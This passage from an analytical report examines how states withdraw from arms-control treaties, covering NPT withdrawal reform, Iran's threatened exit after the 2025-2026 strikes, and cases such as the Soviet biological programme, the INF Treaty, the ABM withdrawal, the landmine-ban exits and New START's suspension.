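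Iran has threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty but, as of early December 2026, says it has made no decision. Its case is still a useful test because the IAEA cannot say where Iran's most highly enriched uranium is or what condition it is in. Other governments therefore cannot tell how much work Iran would still need to do to build a weapon when it gave notice.

### Proposals to make leaving less profitable

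The standard NPT safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state stays in the treaty. A state could import reactors and train engineers for peaceful purposes, then withdraw, send the inspectors home and keep everything it had acquired. Most proposals since 2003 have tried to close this gap.

*The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005) describes many of the ideas for reforming withdrawal. George Bunn had helped to negotiate the treaty for the United States, and Roland Timerbaev for the Soviet Union. The table lists the main ideas and how far the Security Council took them up in Resolution 1887 of 2009.

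| Proposal | Backers | Resolution 1887 |
|---|---|---|
| The Security Council meets promptly after any notice of withdrawal | United States | Promises to address a notice without delay |
| Inspectors immediately verify the leaving state's compliance | A UN panel of senior statesmen | Not included |
| The state stays responsible for earlier breaches | United States, Japan, the UN panel | Affirmed |
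| Suppliers can recover what they sold, or have it put out of use | European Union, Japan | Encourages suppliers to reserve a right of return |
| Everything the state developed for peaceful use stays under safeguards | European Union | Urges suppliers to require this for what they export |

The European Union also wanted the treaty's parties to declare that a withdrawal could threaten international peace and security. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council can respond to such a threat by ordering sanctions or authorizing force.

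Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005, proposed that the UN Security Council adopt a standing resolution in advance, binding on all UN members, for any state that left the treaty after the IAEA had found it in breach of safeguards. The Council would automatically treat the withdrawal as a threat to peace. The state would have to give up, under IAEA supervision, the nuclear material and equipment it had obtained as a member. Goldschmidt hoped that governments would find it easier to agree on a general rule before they knew which of their allies it would affect.

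Taking back imports works only against a state that depends on them. The International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* points out that North Korea mined its own uranium and designed its own small reactor, so a return rule would have done little to stop it. The rule would have the same weakness against Iran, where it would mainly affect the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel. Iran builds its own centrifuges, the machines that worry other governments. The European proposal for continued safeguards would cover the centrifuges too, since Iran says it developed them for peaceful use, but only if Iran let inspectors in.

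### Whether the right to leave is conditional

Bunn and Timerbaev argue that Article X gives a state only a qualified right to leave, since the state must cite extraordinary events. The negotiators added a requirement that the state explain those events to the Security Council, and Bunn and Timerbaev infer that the negotiators wanted someone other than the leaving state to judge the explanation.

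Bunn and Timerbaev conclude that the Security Council could delay or prevent a withdrawal that threatened peace, or set conditions for it. The record of the talks partly supports them but does not go as far. In February 1968 the American delegate said it was important to have a situation that could affect peace "discussed in the Security Council". A few weeks later his Soviet colleague added that the Council would do its work better if it heard the reasons from the state itself.

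They find that North Korea's stated reasons fail their test. The military exercise North Korea complained about was one of many and did not involve nuclear weapons, so it was neither extraordinary nor related to the treaty's subject. They also doubt that the inspectors' alleged bias was related to the subject. This doubt is less convincing, because inspections are one of the main things the treaty requires.

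The United States took the opposite view at the 2005 review conference, one of the meetings the treaty's parties hold about every five years. Its delegate called withdrawal "a sovereign right". Bunn and Timerbaev object that this contradicts the position the United States took when it negotiated the treaty. But the treaty's text partly supports the American view, since a party withdraws "in exercising its national sovereignty" and decides for itself whether events are serious enough to justify withdrawal.

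The history is also less one-sided than Bunn and Timerbaev suggest. Article X was modeled on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and they report that a British and American draft of that treaty listed specific grounds for withdrawal and would have let the leaving state call a conference of all parties to assess the situation. The final test ban contained neither provision, and the NPT's drafters did not restore them. They had a model for collective assessment but instead required notice to the Security Council, which looks more like a duty to explain withdrawal than a duty to get permission for it.

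Whether withdrawal is a sovereign or a conditional right matters less to the Security Council than to governments acting without it. The Council's power comes from the UN Charter, so it could order even a state that had left lawfully to readmit inspectors, provided nine of its fifteen members voted in favour and no permanent member vetoed the order. The United States was therefore consistent in calling withdrawal a sovereign right while asking for a prompt Council meeting after any notice. If the right is conditional, governments acting without the Council have a reason to treat a badly justified exit as invalid. If it is sovereign, they face a problem that the International Peace Institute identifies in North Korea's case, where the legal basis for penalties was unclear because the state had "simply" used a right the treaty gives it.

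### What governments adopted, and what blocked the rest

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1887 unanimously on 24 September 2009, at a meeting of national leaders chaired by President Barack Obama. The Council promised to take up any notice of withdrawal from the treaty "without delay", which improved on its slow response to North Korea in 2003. But it did not say what it would do once it met. It did not make the resolution's export conditions binding or declare in advance that any kind of withdrawal threatens peace. It left the treaty's parties to continue discussing how they might respond together.

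Those discussions produced no agreement, partly because review conferences work by consensus and kept failing over other matters. The 2005 conference agreed on nothing of substance. In 2010 the parties agreed on a 64-point action plan, but none of the points dealt with withdrawal. The conference's separate review of the treaty, which the parties merely noted, recorded differing views on withdrawal. The 2015 conference failed over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and in 2022 Russia blocked the final document over wording on a Ukrainian nuclear plant. The conference of May 2026 also failed to agree on a final document, according to 每经网's *伊朗议会官员：退出《不扩散核武器条约》计划已准备就绪* (2026).

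Many non-aligned states also opposed the proposals because they saw new conditions on withdrawal as another burden on countries without nuclear weapons, while those that had them were slow to disarm. Russia told the 2005 conference that it wanted to make states more accountable for withdrawing, but through political measures that did not change the treaty's provisions.

Amending Article X was never a likely solution. The International Peace Institute reports a widespread fear that opening one article to amendment would open the others and might bring down the treaty. Even a successful amendment would bind only the states that ratified it, so a government that wanted to keep its exit open could choose not to ratify.

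### Iran's uranium after the strikes of June 2025

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970 and has hidden nuclear work before. It kept its enrichment plant at Natanz secret until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003.

Iran made the uranium now in dispute mostly in the open, at declared plants that inspectors visited. It built up the stock after the United States abandoned the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, not far below weapons grade. By the agency's measure, that is enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriches it further.

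| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The IAEA's Board finds Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran declares a new enrichment plant at Isfahan |
| 13–24 June | Israel, later joined by the United States, bombs Iran's nuclear sites |
| 2 July | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA |
| 9 September | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on steps towards renewed inspections |
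| 27 September | UN sanctions on Iran return |
| 20 November | Iran declares the Cairo agreement void after a critical vote by the IAEA's Board |
| 28 February 2026 | Israel and the United States attack again and kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei |
| 18 June | Iran and the United States sign a memorandum on ending the war |
| 17 August | The 60 days they had set aside for a final agreement run out |

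Iran's July 2025 law made inspections depend on the approval of the Supreme National Security Council, the country's top security body, and on guarantees for the safety of nuclear sites and scientists. The treaty's safeguards include no such conditions, so Iran stayed in the treaty while refusing much of what the treaty required.

The sanctions returned through snapback, a procedure the Security Council created in 2015 to support that year's agreement. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025 by notifying the Council that Iran was not performing its commitments. The old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so neither Russia nor China could stop them with a veto. Both have refused to recognize the restored sanctions.

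Snapback is the nearest thing so far to the automatic response that Goldschmidt wanted. It shows that governments can agree on a penalty in advance and prevent a veto from blocking it. But after the sanctions returned, Iran did not readmit inspectors to the bombed sites, and two months later it dropped the Cairo agreement. The bombing may have had more to do with this than the sanctions, but the case gives little reason to think that automatic penalties alone would bring a state back into compliance.

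By late 2026, inspectors had been unable to track Iran's uranium stock for almost a year and a half. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes of 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but Iran has not said what happened to the uranium. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's Board on 19 November that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of it. Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken record, kept through inspections, seals and cameras, that lets the agency say how much material there is and where it is. Once the record breaks, inspectors have to find and measure the material again.

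The new plant at Isfahan leaves an even larger gap. The agency had planned to inspect it on 13 June 2025, but the bombing began that morning. The agency told its members in November 2026 that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats think the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said in March that he believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was there too.

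In the last quarter, inspectors visited only Bushehr, from 12 to 15 September. The four Western governments say there is no technical reason to keep inspectors away from the damaged sites, and the agency says it could return at short notice. On 13 November, the agency asked Iran to allow at least "incremental steps", according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News).

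### The bills to leave

On 20 September 2026, member of parliament Hossein Ali Haji Deligani submitted an exit bill under the most urgent procedure, arguing that after two rounds of attacks the treaty brought Iran only harm. Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026) also quotes a colleague, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who said that higher officials had ruled out withdrawal. Ardestani thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, and he warned that even debating withdrawal in parliament could hurt the country.

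The bill's supporters continued to press for withdrawal. Ali Nikzad, the deputy speaker, said that parliament would consider it, according to Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026). By November, members of the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, had joined the calls to reconsider membership. On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said that exit bills were drafted and registered. In remarks carried by Haqqin.az's *Иран готов экстренно выйти из ДНЯО* (2026), he said that parliament would pass them urgently to give officials legal cover as soon as the country's leadership decided to leave.

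The same day, foreign ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei said that Iran had not decided to withdraw, according to Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026). He said Iran would consult Russia and China but make its own decisions on national security. In an interview reported in Naharnet's *Iran says allies China, Russia oppose change in nuclear doctrine* (2026), Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that both countries oppose a change in Iran's nuclear doctrine, its stated policy of not building nuclear weapons, and that the doctrine had not changed.

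Two weeks later Araghchi sounded less settled. At the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference in Qatar, on 5 December, he called changing the doctrine a legitimate question and said Iranians were debating it, according to RT en Español's *Ahora es una pregunta legítima* (2026). *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that he also warned of a "very dangerous" situation, and that Qatar said it was working with Pakistan and others to advance diplomacy between Iran and the United States. Changing the doctrine is a separate decision from leaving the treaty, because Iran could leave without building a weapon or try to build one while still a member.

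### Iran's complaint, and the case that it is bargaining

Iran denies that it wants nuclear weapons, and its officials still cite a religious ruling by Ali Khamenei that forbids them. His son and successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, has not issued a decree overturning it. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said in September that Iran remained committed to the ruling but added, "we do not know what will happen in the future", according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026).

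Iran's main complaint is that it accepted inspections and was bombed anyway. Baghaei said in October that Iran had fully honoured its obligations since 1970 and had still suffered military attacks and the assassination of its scientists, according to Sputnik Iran's *بقائی* (2026). Iran also blames the IAEA for not condemning the strikes. In letters to the agency, it has objected to continuing American threats and to a US reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme. It says it will resume full safeguards when "the relevant legal and actual conditions permit it", according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

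Iran's claim to full compliance is wrong, given its secret work before 2003 and the Board's finding of June 2025. But the attacks would give it a much better argument under Article X than North Korea had. Bombing inspected nuclear sites is extraordinary and closely related to the treaty's subject, and the war killed the country's leader. Even on Bunn and Timerbaev's stricter reading, the Council would struggle to call these reasons inadequate. The United States, which took part in the attacks, could veto any Council decision.

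There is good evidence that the threats are at least partly a bargaining tactic. Rezaei told Al Jazeera that the decision would depend on American behaviour, and in the same interview listed Iran's conditions for ending the war, including the release of frozen assets and an end to the naval blockade. By November he was more specific, saying that Iran could leave if hostilities resumed, according to Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026). A bill that needs only a signal from the leadership is well suited to bargaining. When a reporter asked Baghaei whether the foreign ministry meant to use the bill as diplomatic leverage, he said only that the debate was very serious.

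Iran has made such threats before without acting on them. In January 2020 its foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said Iran would leave the NPT if European governments took its case to the Security Council. They did so in August 2025, but Iran stayed in the treaty. In September, just as the sanctions were about to return, President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran had no intention of leaving.

That record makes a sudden exit less likely, but it is a poor guide to what Iran would do after another attack. In 2020 membership still seemed to give Iran some protection. Two wars have since weakened the case for membership within Iran, and the man who issued the ruling against nuclear weapons that officials cite is dead. But leaving would anger Russia and China, and it could endanger the fuel supply for Bushehr, because the treaty bars members from supplying nuclear fuel to states outside it without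 safeguards. Leaving might also provoke the attack that Iran says it wants to deter.

### What three months' notice would be worth

How soon Iran could build a nuclear weapon depends on whether it can recover its uranium, how quickly it can enrich it further, and how long it would then need to make the weapon. The published estimates below cover different parts of this process, and all predate the 2026 war, in which nuclear sites came under attack again.

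| Estimate | Made by | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon, before the strikes | US Defense Intelligence Agency, May 2025 | Probably less than a week |
| Making a weapon once the material is ready | General Mark Milley, March 2023 | Several months |
| Restarting some enrichment after the strikes | Grossi, June 2025 | A matter of months |
| Overall delay to the programme from the strikes | US Defense Department, July 2025 | One to two years |

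These figures can't simply be added up. The estimate of less than a week depended on working plants, which Iran no longer had after June 2025 unless it has secret ones. The American estimate of the overall delay came from a government that had just carried out some of the strikes and had reason to present them as a success. Anyone who believes Iran cannot reach its uranium will estimate a much longer remaining time than someone who thinks Iran moved it before the strikes.

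Suppose Iran would need twelve months to build a nuclear weapon after deciding to do so. It might give notice of withdrawal on the first day, or after months of secret work. The table shows how much warning the announcement would give other governments.

| Secret work before notice | Warning if work continues | Warning if work stops for three months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 15 months |
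| 6 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 9 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 11 months | 1 month | 4 months |

A pause would lengthen the warning by a quarter if Iran had done nothing in advance, and quadruple it if Iran had one month of work left. Iran would have the least reason to pause in the second case.

Other governments would also have to guess which row of the table applied to Iran, whereas North Korea's broken seals had shown them roughly when the dangerous work began. A government that guessed twelve months might spend the notice period negotiating when only one month of work remained, while one that feared the last row might attack Iran when it had only sent a withdrawal letter.

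The three-month notice period would be long enough to reduce this uncertainty if Iran cooperated. Inspectors could visit the tunnels at Isfahan, measure any uranium they found and ask where the new plant is. Iran would still be a party until the notice expired, so it would have to let them in. But it has had the same obligation since June 2025 and has kept them away from the bombed sites for almost 18 months. A letter of withdrawal would give inspectors no new right of access. The UN panel's proposal for immediate verification after any notice is aimed at this problem, but the Council would have to enforce it, because Iran's previous refusals suggest that an order alone would not be enough.

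Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and Israel and the United States attacked in February 2026, both times while Iran was still a party to the treaty and had given no notice of withdrawal. Iran therefore has reason to fear that announcing its exit would leave it less time to finish a weapon, if it wanted one. Ardestani's suggestion of leaving only after Iran has a weapon would avoid that risk. It is one legislator's opinion and contradicts Iran's official policy, but a government that followed it would already have a weapon when the three months' notice began.

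## States that hid without leaving, and states that left without hiding

Germany and North Korea prepared in secret and then renounced their treaties. The Soviet Union and later Russia broke other arms treaties for years without giving notice of withdrawal. The United States and five of Russia's neighbours left treaties openly without first breaking them in secret.

| Case | Notice due | Notice given | Result |
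|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 3 months | None | Secret work for about 20 years, admitted in 1992 |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | 6 months | None by Russia, 6 months by the United States | Treaty ended in August 2019 |
| US exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | 6 months, from December 2001 | Free in June 2002 |
| Five exits from the landmine ban | 6 months, longer for a state at war | 6 months, from summer 2025 | All free by February 2026 |
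| Russia's suspension of New START | 3 months to withdraw | None | Data exchange ended in 2023, and inspections, halted since 2020, never resumed |

### Two decades of Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in April 1972. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Communist Party leadership had approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme at the very end of 1971.

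The United States had announced the end of its offensive biological programme in November 1969 and was destroying its stocks. Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention had included a ban on research and a right to inspect suspected sites. The American and Soviet negotiators removed both, which left the other parties with little chance of catching a violator unless someone talked.

The Soviet programme became illegal when the convention took effect in March 1975. It grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production sites, including those of the nominally civilian organization Biopreparat. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and their delivery systems. It also kept at least seven or eight plants in reserve, which together could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

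In October 1989 the director of one of the main laboratories, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. In March 1990 the American and British governments asked Moscow to end the programme, and they raised it as many as fifteen times between that May and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied that it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 under American pressure. That September Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to visits, but its negotiators stalled until the talks stopped in 1996. The three main laboratories were still closed in 2014, and NDU Press (2016) reports that under Vladimir Putin senior Russian officials have gone back to lying about the programme.

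The Soviet Union could have lawfully left the Biological Weapons Convention on three months' notice. But leaving would have alerted the United States and given it a reason to rebuild the programme it had just scrapped. By staying, the Soviet Union faced a rival without biological weapons and ran little risk itself, since nobody could inspect its sites.

It is hard to show that Soviet leaders reasoned this way. They may have thought that both sides were cheating, because American agencies used a double agent until mid-1971 to feed Soviet intelligence false reports of a secret American programme. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the false reports did not affect the decision. The Soviet programme's military value was also modest. In 1990 the stockpiles still contained no genetically modified strains, and the delivery systems could not reach any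 part of the United States except Alaska.

### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whatever warhead they carried. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile, the 9M729.

Daniel Coats, the American director of national intelligence, later explained the charge in ODNI's briefing *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*. The treaty allowed a state to test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to base that missile on ships or aircraft. According to Coats, Russia fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia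 a long-range missile it could launch from a vehicle.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Russia probably begins developing the missile, by the American account |
| 2013 | United States raises the matter with Russia |
| 2015 | Russia completes its flight tests |
| 4 December 2018 | United States gives Russia 60 days to comply |
| 2 February 2019 | United States suspends its obligations and gives six months' notice, and Russia suspends too |
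| March 2019 | United States announces that it will make missile parts |
| 2 August 2019 | American withdrawal takes effect |
| 18 August 2019 | United States tests a ground-launched cruise missile |
| 4 August 2025 | Russia ends its own promise not to deploy such missiles |

By early 2019, American intelligence agencies believed that Russia had deployed four battalions with just under 100 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *INF Treaty Suspension Opens the Door to New Missile Pursuits*.

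Russia denied everything at first. Coats said it acknowledged the missile's existence only after the United States published its designation, and then maintained that the missile could not fly far enough to break the treaty. The Russian defence ministry put the missile's maximum range at less than 480 kilometres, according to TASS's *Moscow to consider INF Treaty mandatory for Russia, US after February 2* (2019). Outsiders cannot easily check that figure, because the United States has not published all its evidence. But Russia's change of story and its refusal to answer questions about the tests from the fixed launcher count against it.

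Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov also accused the United States of being in breach since 1999, when he said it began testing armed drones that resembled banned cruise missiles, according to the American Society of International Law. This charge looks fairly weak, since drones, unlike cruise missiles, normally return.

Russia's complaint about the Mk-41 launcher was stronger. American warships use the Mk-41 to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, and the United States had installed a version on land at a missile defence base in Romania, insisting that it could not fire offensive missiles. Sixteen days after leaving the treaty, the United States fired a Tomahawk from an Mk-41 on land. Putin called the American violation "evident, and impossible to dispute". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Tests Ground-Launched Cruise Missile* points out that the test launcher had a different configuration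 from the one in Romania. The test therefore did not prove a violation, but it made Russia's worry look more reasonable than American officials had admitted.

### What Russia gained by staying

Russia had some grounds for leaving the INF Treaty lawfully. In the 2000s it complained to the Bush administration that China and other nuclear powers were free to build missiles that Russia had given up. Coats believed Russia stayed in the treaty "to keep the United States constrained while it quietly built and deployed" its own force. A public exit would have freed the United States to put missiles back in Europe, where they could reach Moscow, while Russian missiles of the same class could not reach most of the United States.

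This reading of Russia's motives comes from its accuser, but it fits what happened. The White House counted nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings with Russia about the 9M729 missile. In that time, American forces deployed no missiles of the banned kind, while Russia, if the American account is right, finished testing the 9M729 and deployed it.

A violator can therefore gain more by staying in a treaty than by leaving it. While it stays, it can have the forbidden weapon while the others go without, but withdrawing would free them to build it too. This can work even after the others find out, as long as they prefer a damaged treaty to none. The gain depends on what the others would have built without the treaty. The United States already had similar missiles on ships and aircraft, so Russia probably gained less than its advantage in land-based missiles alone.

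After the treaty ended, Russia tried to keep some of this advantage with a moratorium. Putin promised in 2019 not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. The United States and its NATO allies rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729.

On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by its promised moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles. The statement cited American exercises in the Philippines and Australia with Typhon, a ground launcher that can fire Tomahawks (Liang, 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*), and said that Western deployments posed "a direct threat" to Russia (TASS, *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium on deployment*). But Russia had fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik,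 at Ukraine in November 2024, and Putin had announced its serial production three days before the statement. Because the moratorium was only a promise, Russia could drop it without notice.

### Suspension and notice on the same day

In December 2018, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to comply. He said American tests and deployments were on hold until then, according to The Moscow Times (2018). On 2 February 2019, the United States gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, which it offered to drop if Russia destroyed its missiles in that time. It also suspended its own obligations immediately. *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) explains that the suspension was based on Russia's material breach. The United States cited customary international law because it has never ratified the Vienna Convention, whose Article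 60 contains the rule on suspension for material breach.

In January Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, had called an American suspension "null and void" and insisted that the treaty would still bind both countries. On the day the United States suspended the treaty, Putin announced that Russia was suspending it too.

Notice periods usually protect the parties that stay in a treaty from the one that leaves. Here the party giving notice had, by its own account, been keeping to the limit, while the other already had the missiles. Without the suspension, the United States would have had to observe the ban for another six months. A notice period therefore also binds a party that others have cheated, unless it is allowed to suspend its obligations at once.

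In March the Pentagon announced that it would begin making parts for a ground-launched cruise missile. Its spokeswoman said that before 2 February this work "would have been inconsistent with our obligations", according to The Week's *Month after INF treaty pullout, US begins work on cruise missile parts* (2019). The Pentagon said it could reverse the work if Russia complied by August. If the United States had given notice of withdrawal without suspending its obligations, it would have had to wait almost five more months to start. It did not use the suspension to fly a missile early. The test took place in August, and the Pentagon had announced it in March, according to DW's *US tests first cruise missile after treaty pullout* (2019).

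Those five months probably made little difference to the military balance. The treaty did not ban research, and Breaking Defense reports that as early as 2013 the Pentagon was looking at missiles it could field quickly if the treaty collapsed. CSIS, a Washington research institute, dates White House approval for research on a ground-launched cruise missile to 2017. Yet the US Army did not take Typhon to the Philippines until 2024, about five years after the notice. The suspension would have mattered much more if the United States had already finished a missile.

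Waiting before suspending the treaty also helped the United States win allied support. European allies were reportedly dismayed when President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave it. The following February, after the 60-day ultimatum and further consultation, NATO's secretary general said that all the allies fully supported the decision.

### The American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

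The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against long-range missiles. Its supporters feared that if one side built such a defence, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm it. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of US withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002 (Bush, 2002, *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*).

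The treaty required the United States to name the extraordinary events behind its decision. In its diplomatic note, printed in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States cited the spread of weapons of mass destruction and ballistic missiles to other states and to armed groups. It did not accuse Russia of a violation, and it described relations with Russia as cooperative.

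The Pentagon started preparing a missile defence site at Fort Greely, Alaska, in 2001. When Bush gave notice, it already planned to begin building missile silos and a command centre in Alaska the following spring, according to PBS (2001). The groundbreaking ceremony took place on 15 June 2002, two days after the treaty ended, and six silos were to be ready by September 2004. Boese (2002), in *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted*, notes that the site would have been legal under the treaty if the United States had built it strictly for testing. The Pentagon called it a test site but also said it could use the interceptors in an emergency.

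The army lowered the first interceptor into its silo at Fort Greely in July 2004, 31 months after the notice of withdrawal. The notice period took up about a fifth of that time and probably delayed the work by a few months at most. Like Japan with the *Yamato*, the United States had prepared as far as it lawfully could before the treaty limits ended, but it announced its plans and dates instead of hiding them.

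Russia had criticized withdrawal for years but said almost nothing on the day it took effect. Its defence minister called the American defences "virtual" and saw no need for an immediate response. Russia did declare itself no longer bound by START II, a nuclear arms reduction treaty that had never entered into force. Russia and the United States had used the notice period to finish a new agreement on cutting strategic weapons, which they signed in May 2002.

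The six months' notice helped Russia stay calm, but the main reasons were that any working defence was still years away and that Putin wanted good relations with Washington. In the United States, 31 members of the House of Representatives sued to stop the withdrawal, arguing that the president could not withdraw from a treaty on his own. They filed two days before the notice ran out, and a court dismissed the case that December.

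### Leaving the landmine ban while still at peace

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. A party may withdraw on six months' notice and must fully explain why. If it is at war when the six months end, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over. The text of these rules appears in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), the notice informing other governments of Estonia's decision to withdraw.

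| State | Notice | Exit |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

MAG, a mine-clearance charity, expressed regret over the three Baltic exits on the day they took effect. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) confirms that all five states have now left.

All five cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia never joined the convention and has the world's largest stock of anti-personnel mines, so its neighbours had accepted a limit that did not apply to the army they feared. They also could not have suspended the convention over a Russian breach, as the United States did with the INF Treaty, because Russia could not breach a convention it did not belong to. Lawful withdrawal was the only clear way out, and they could count on it only in peacetime.

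Ukraine had already lost that option, because even if it gave notice, its withdrawal would not take effect while the war continued. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention, arguing that nobody could have foreseen its present circumstances when it joined. ICDS (2026), an Estonian research institute, finds this argument hard to sustain because the convention is meant to restrain the use of mines in war. At a meeting in December 2025, the other parties rejected the suspension and called on Ukraine to work within the convention.

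The rule for states at war is meant to stop governments from dropping a humanitarian ban when they are most tempted to use the weapon, but it also gives a state that fears an attack a reason to leave early. If Russia had attacked Estonia in autumn 2025 and the fighting had lasted past 27 December, Estonia would have remained bound despite having given notice. ICDS concludes that the five states left while they still lawfully could. A longer notice period would have pushed them to decide sooner, on weaker evidence that a war was coming.

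Finland did not hurry to arm in secret. It had destroyed its stock of about a million mines by 2015, and according to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026), its army began preparing to buy new ones as soon as the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The army wants a million mines from Finnish manufacturers for about 100 million euros, with production to start in 2028. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland’s mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026), Finland's mines are expected to be fully operational by the end of 2027. That is hard to reconcile with production starting in 2028, unless Finland first gets mines elsewhere. On either date, the notice period covers only a small part of the time between Finland's announcement and a full supply of mines.

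Openness also had a military use. A state that wants to deter an invasion gains little from hiding its preparations, and ICDS argues that by announcing their plans, the five states signalled they were ready to defend themselves and made it harder for Russia to plan an attack.

Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Other members responded only with statements. The parties expressed "regret" in the report of their December meeting, and New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the wording was too weak. But the departing states had followed the rules, and some other members openly sympathized with their fear of Russia.

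### How Russia suspended New START without notice

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and gave each side the right to inspect the other's bases. Either could withdraw on three months' notice. On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, and a Russian law made this official a week later. Russia gave no notice of withdrawal, and the treaty had no clause on suspension.

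Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. The United States declared Russia in breach at the end of January 2023. Three weeks later Russia claimed a right to refuse inspections, as it was already doing, and also stopped exchanging data on its forces. It said it would still observe the limits on warheads and launchers.

Russia justified the suspension mainly by citing American hostility and support for Ukraine. It also had an older complaint about how the United States had converted some submarines, bombers and launch sites so they no longer counted under the treaty. In 2019 the Arms Control Association called this complaint understandable but noted that the treaty let each side choose its own conversion procedure. Russia's claim of an American breach was therefore much weaker than the American claim over the 9M729.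 The United States called the suspension legally invalid.

If Russia had withdrawn, the United States would have been free of the limits after three months. By suspending instead, Russia ended the data exchange at once, continued to keep inspectors out and still faced an American arsenal under the same ceiling. Immediate suspension therefore helps a party that others have cheated, but it can also help one that merely claims to have been cheated, unless someone else can judge the accusation.

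In response, the United States stopped sending Russia its twice-yearly data in March 2023 and most notifications that June, but it kept to the treaty's limits and offered to reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance. American officials later reported that without inspections and data they could no longer confirm that Russia was below the warhead limit. Inspections never resumed before the treaty expired in February 2026.

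## Why states hide first and leave later: the cases compared

In most of these cases, other governments knew a good deal about the preparations, and some of the states never left their treaties.

| Case | Length of secret work | What the state prepared | What others knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | About 13 years, to 1935 | Designs, trained officers and small stocks, then a larger army from 1933 | Much of it |
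| Japan | Cruisers from the late 1920s, battleship plans mostly in 1935–1937 | Oversized cruisers, plans for giant battleships | Rough reports of the battleship plans, little about the cruisers |
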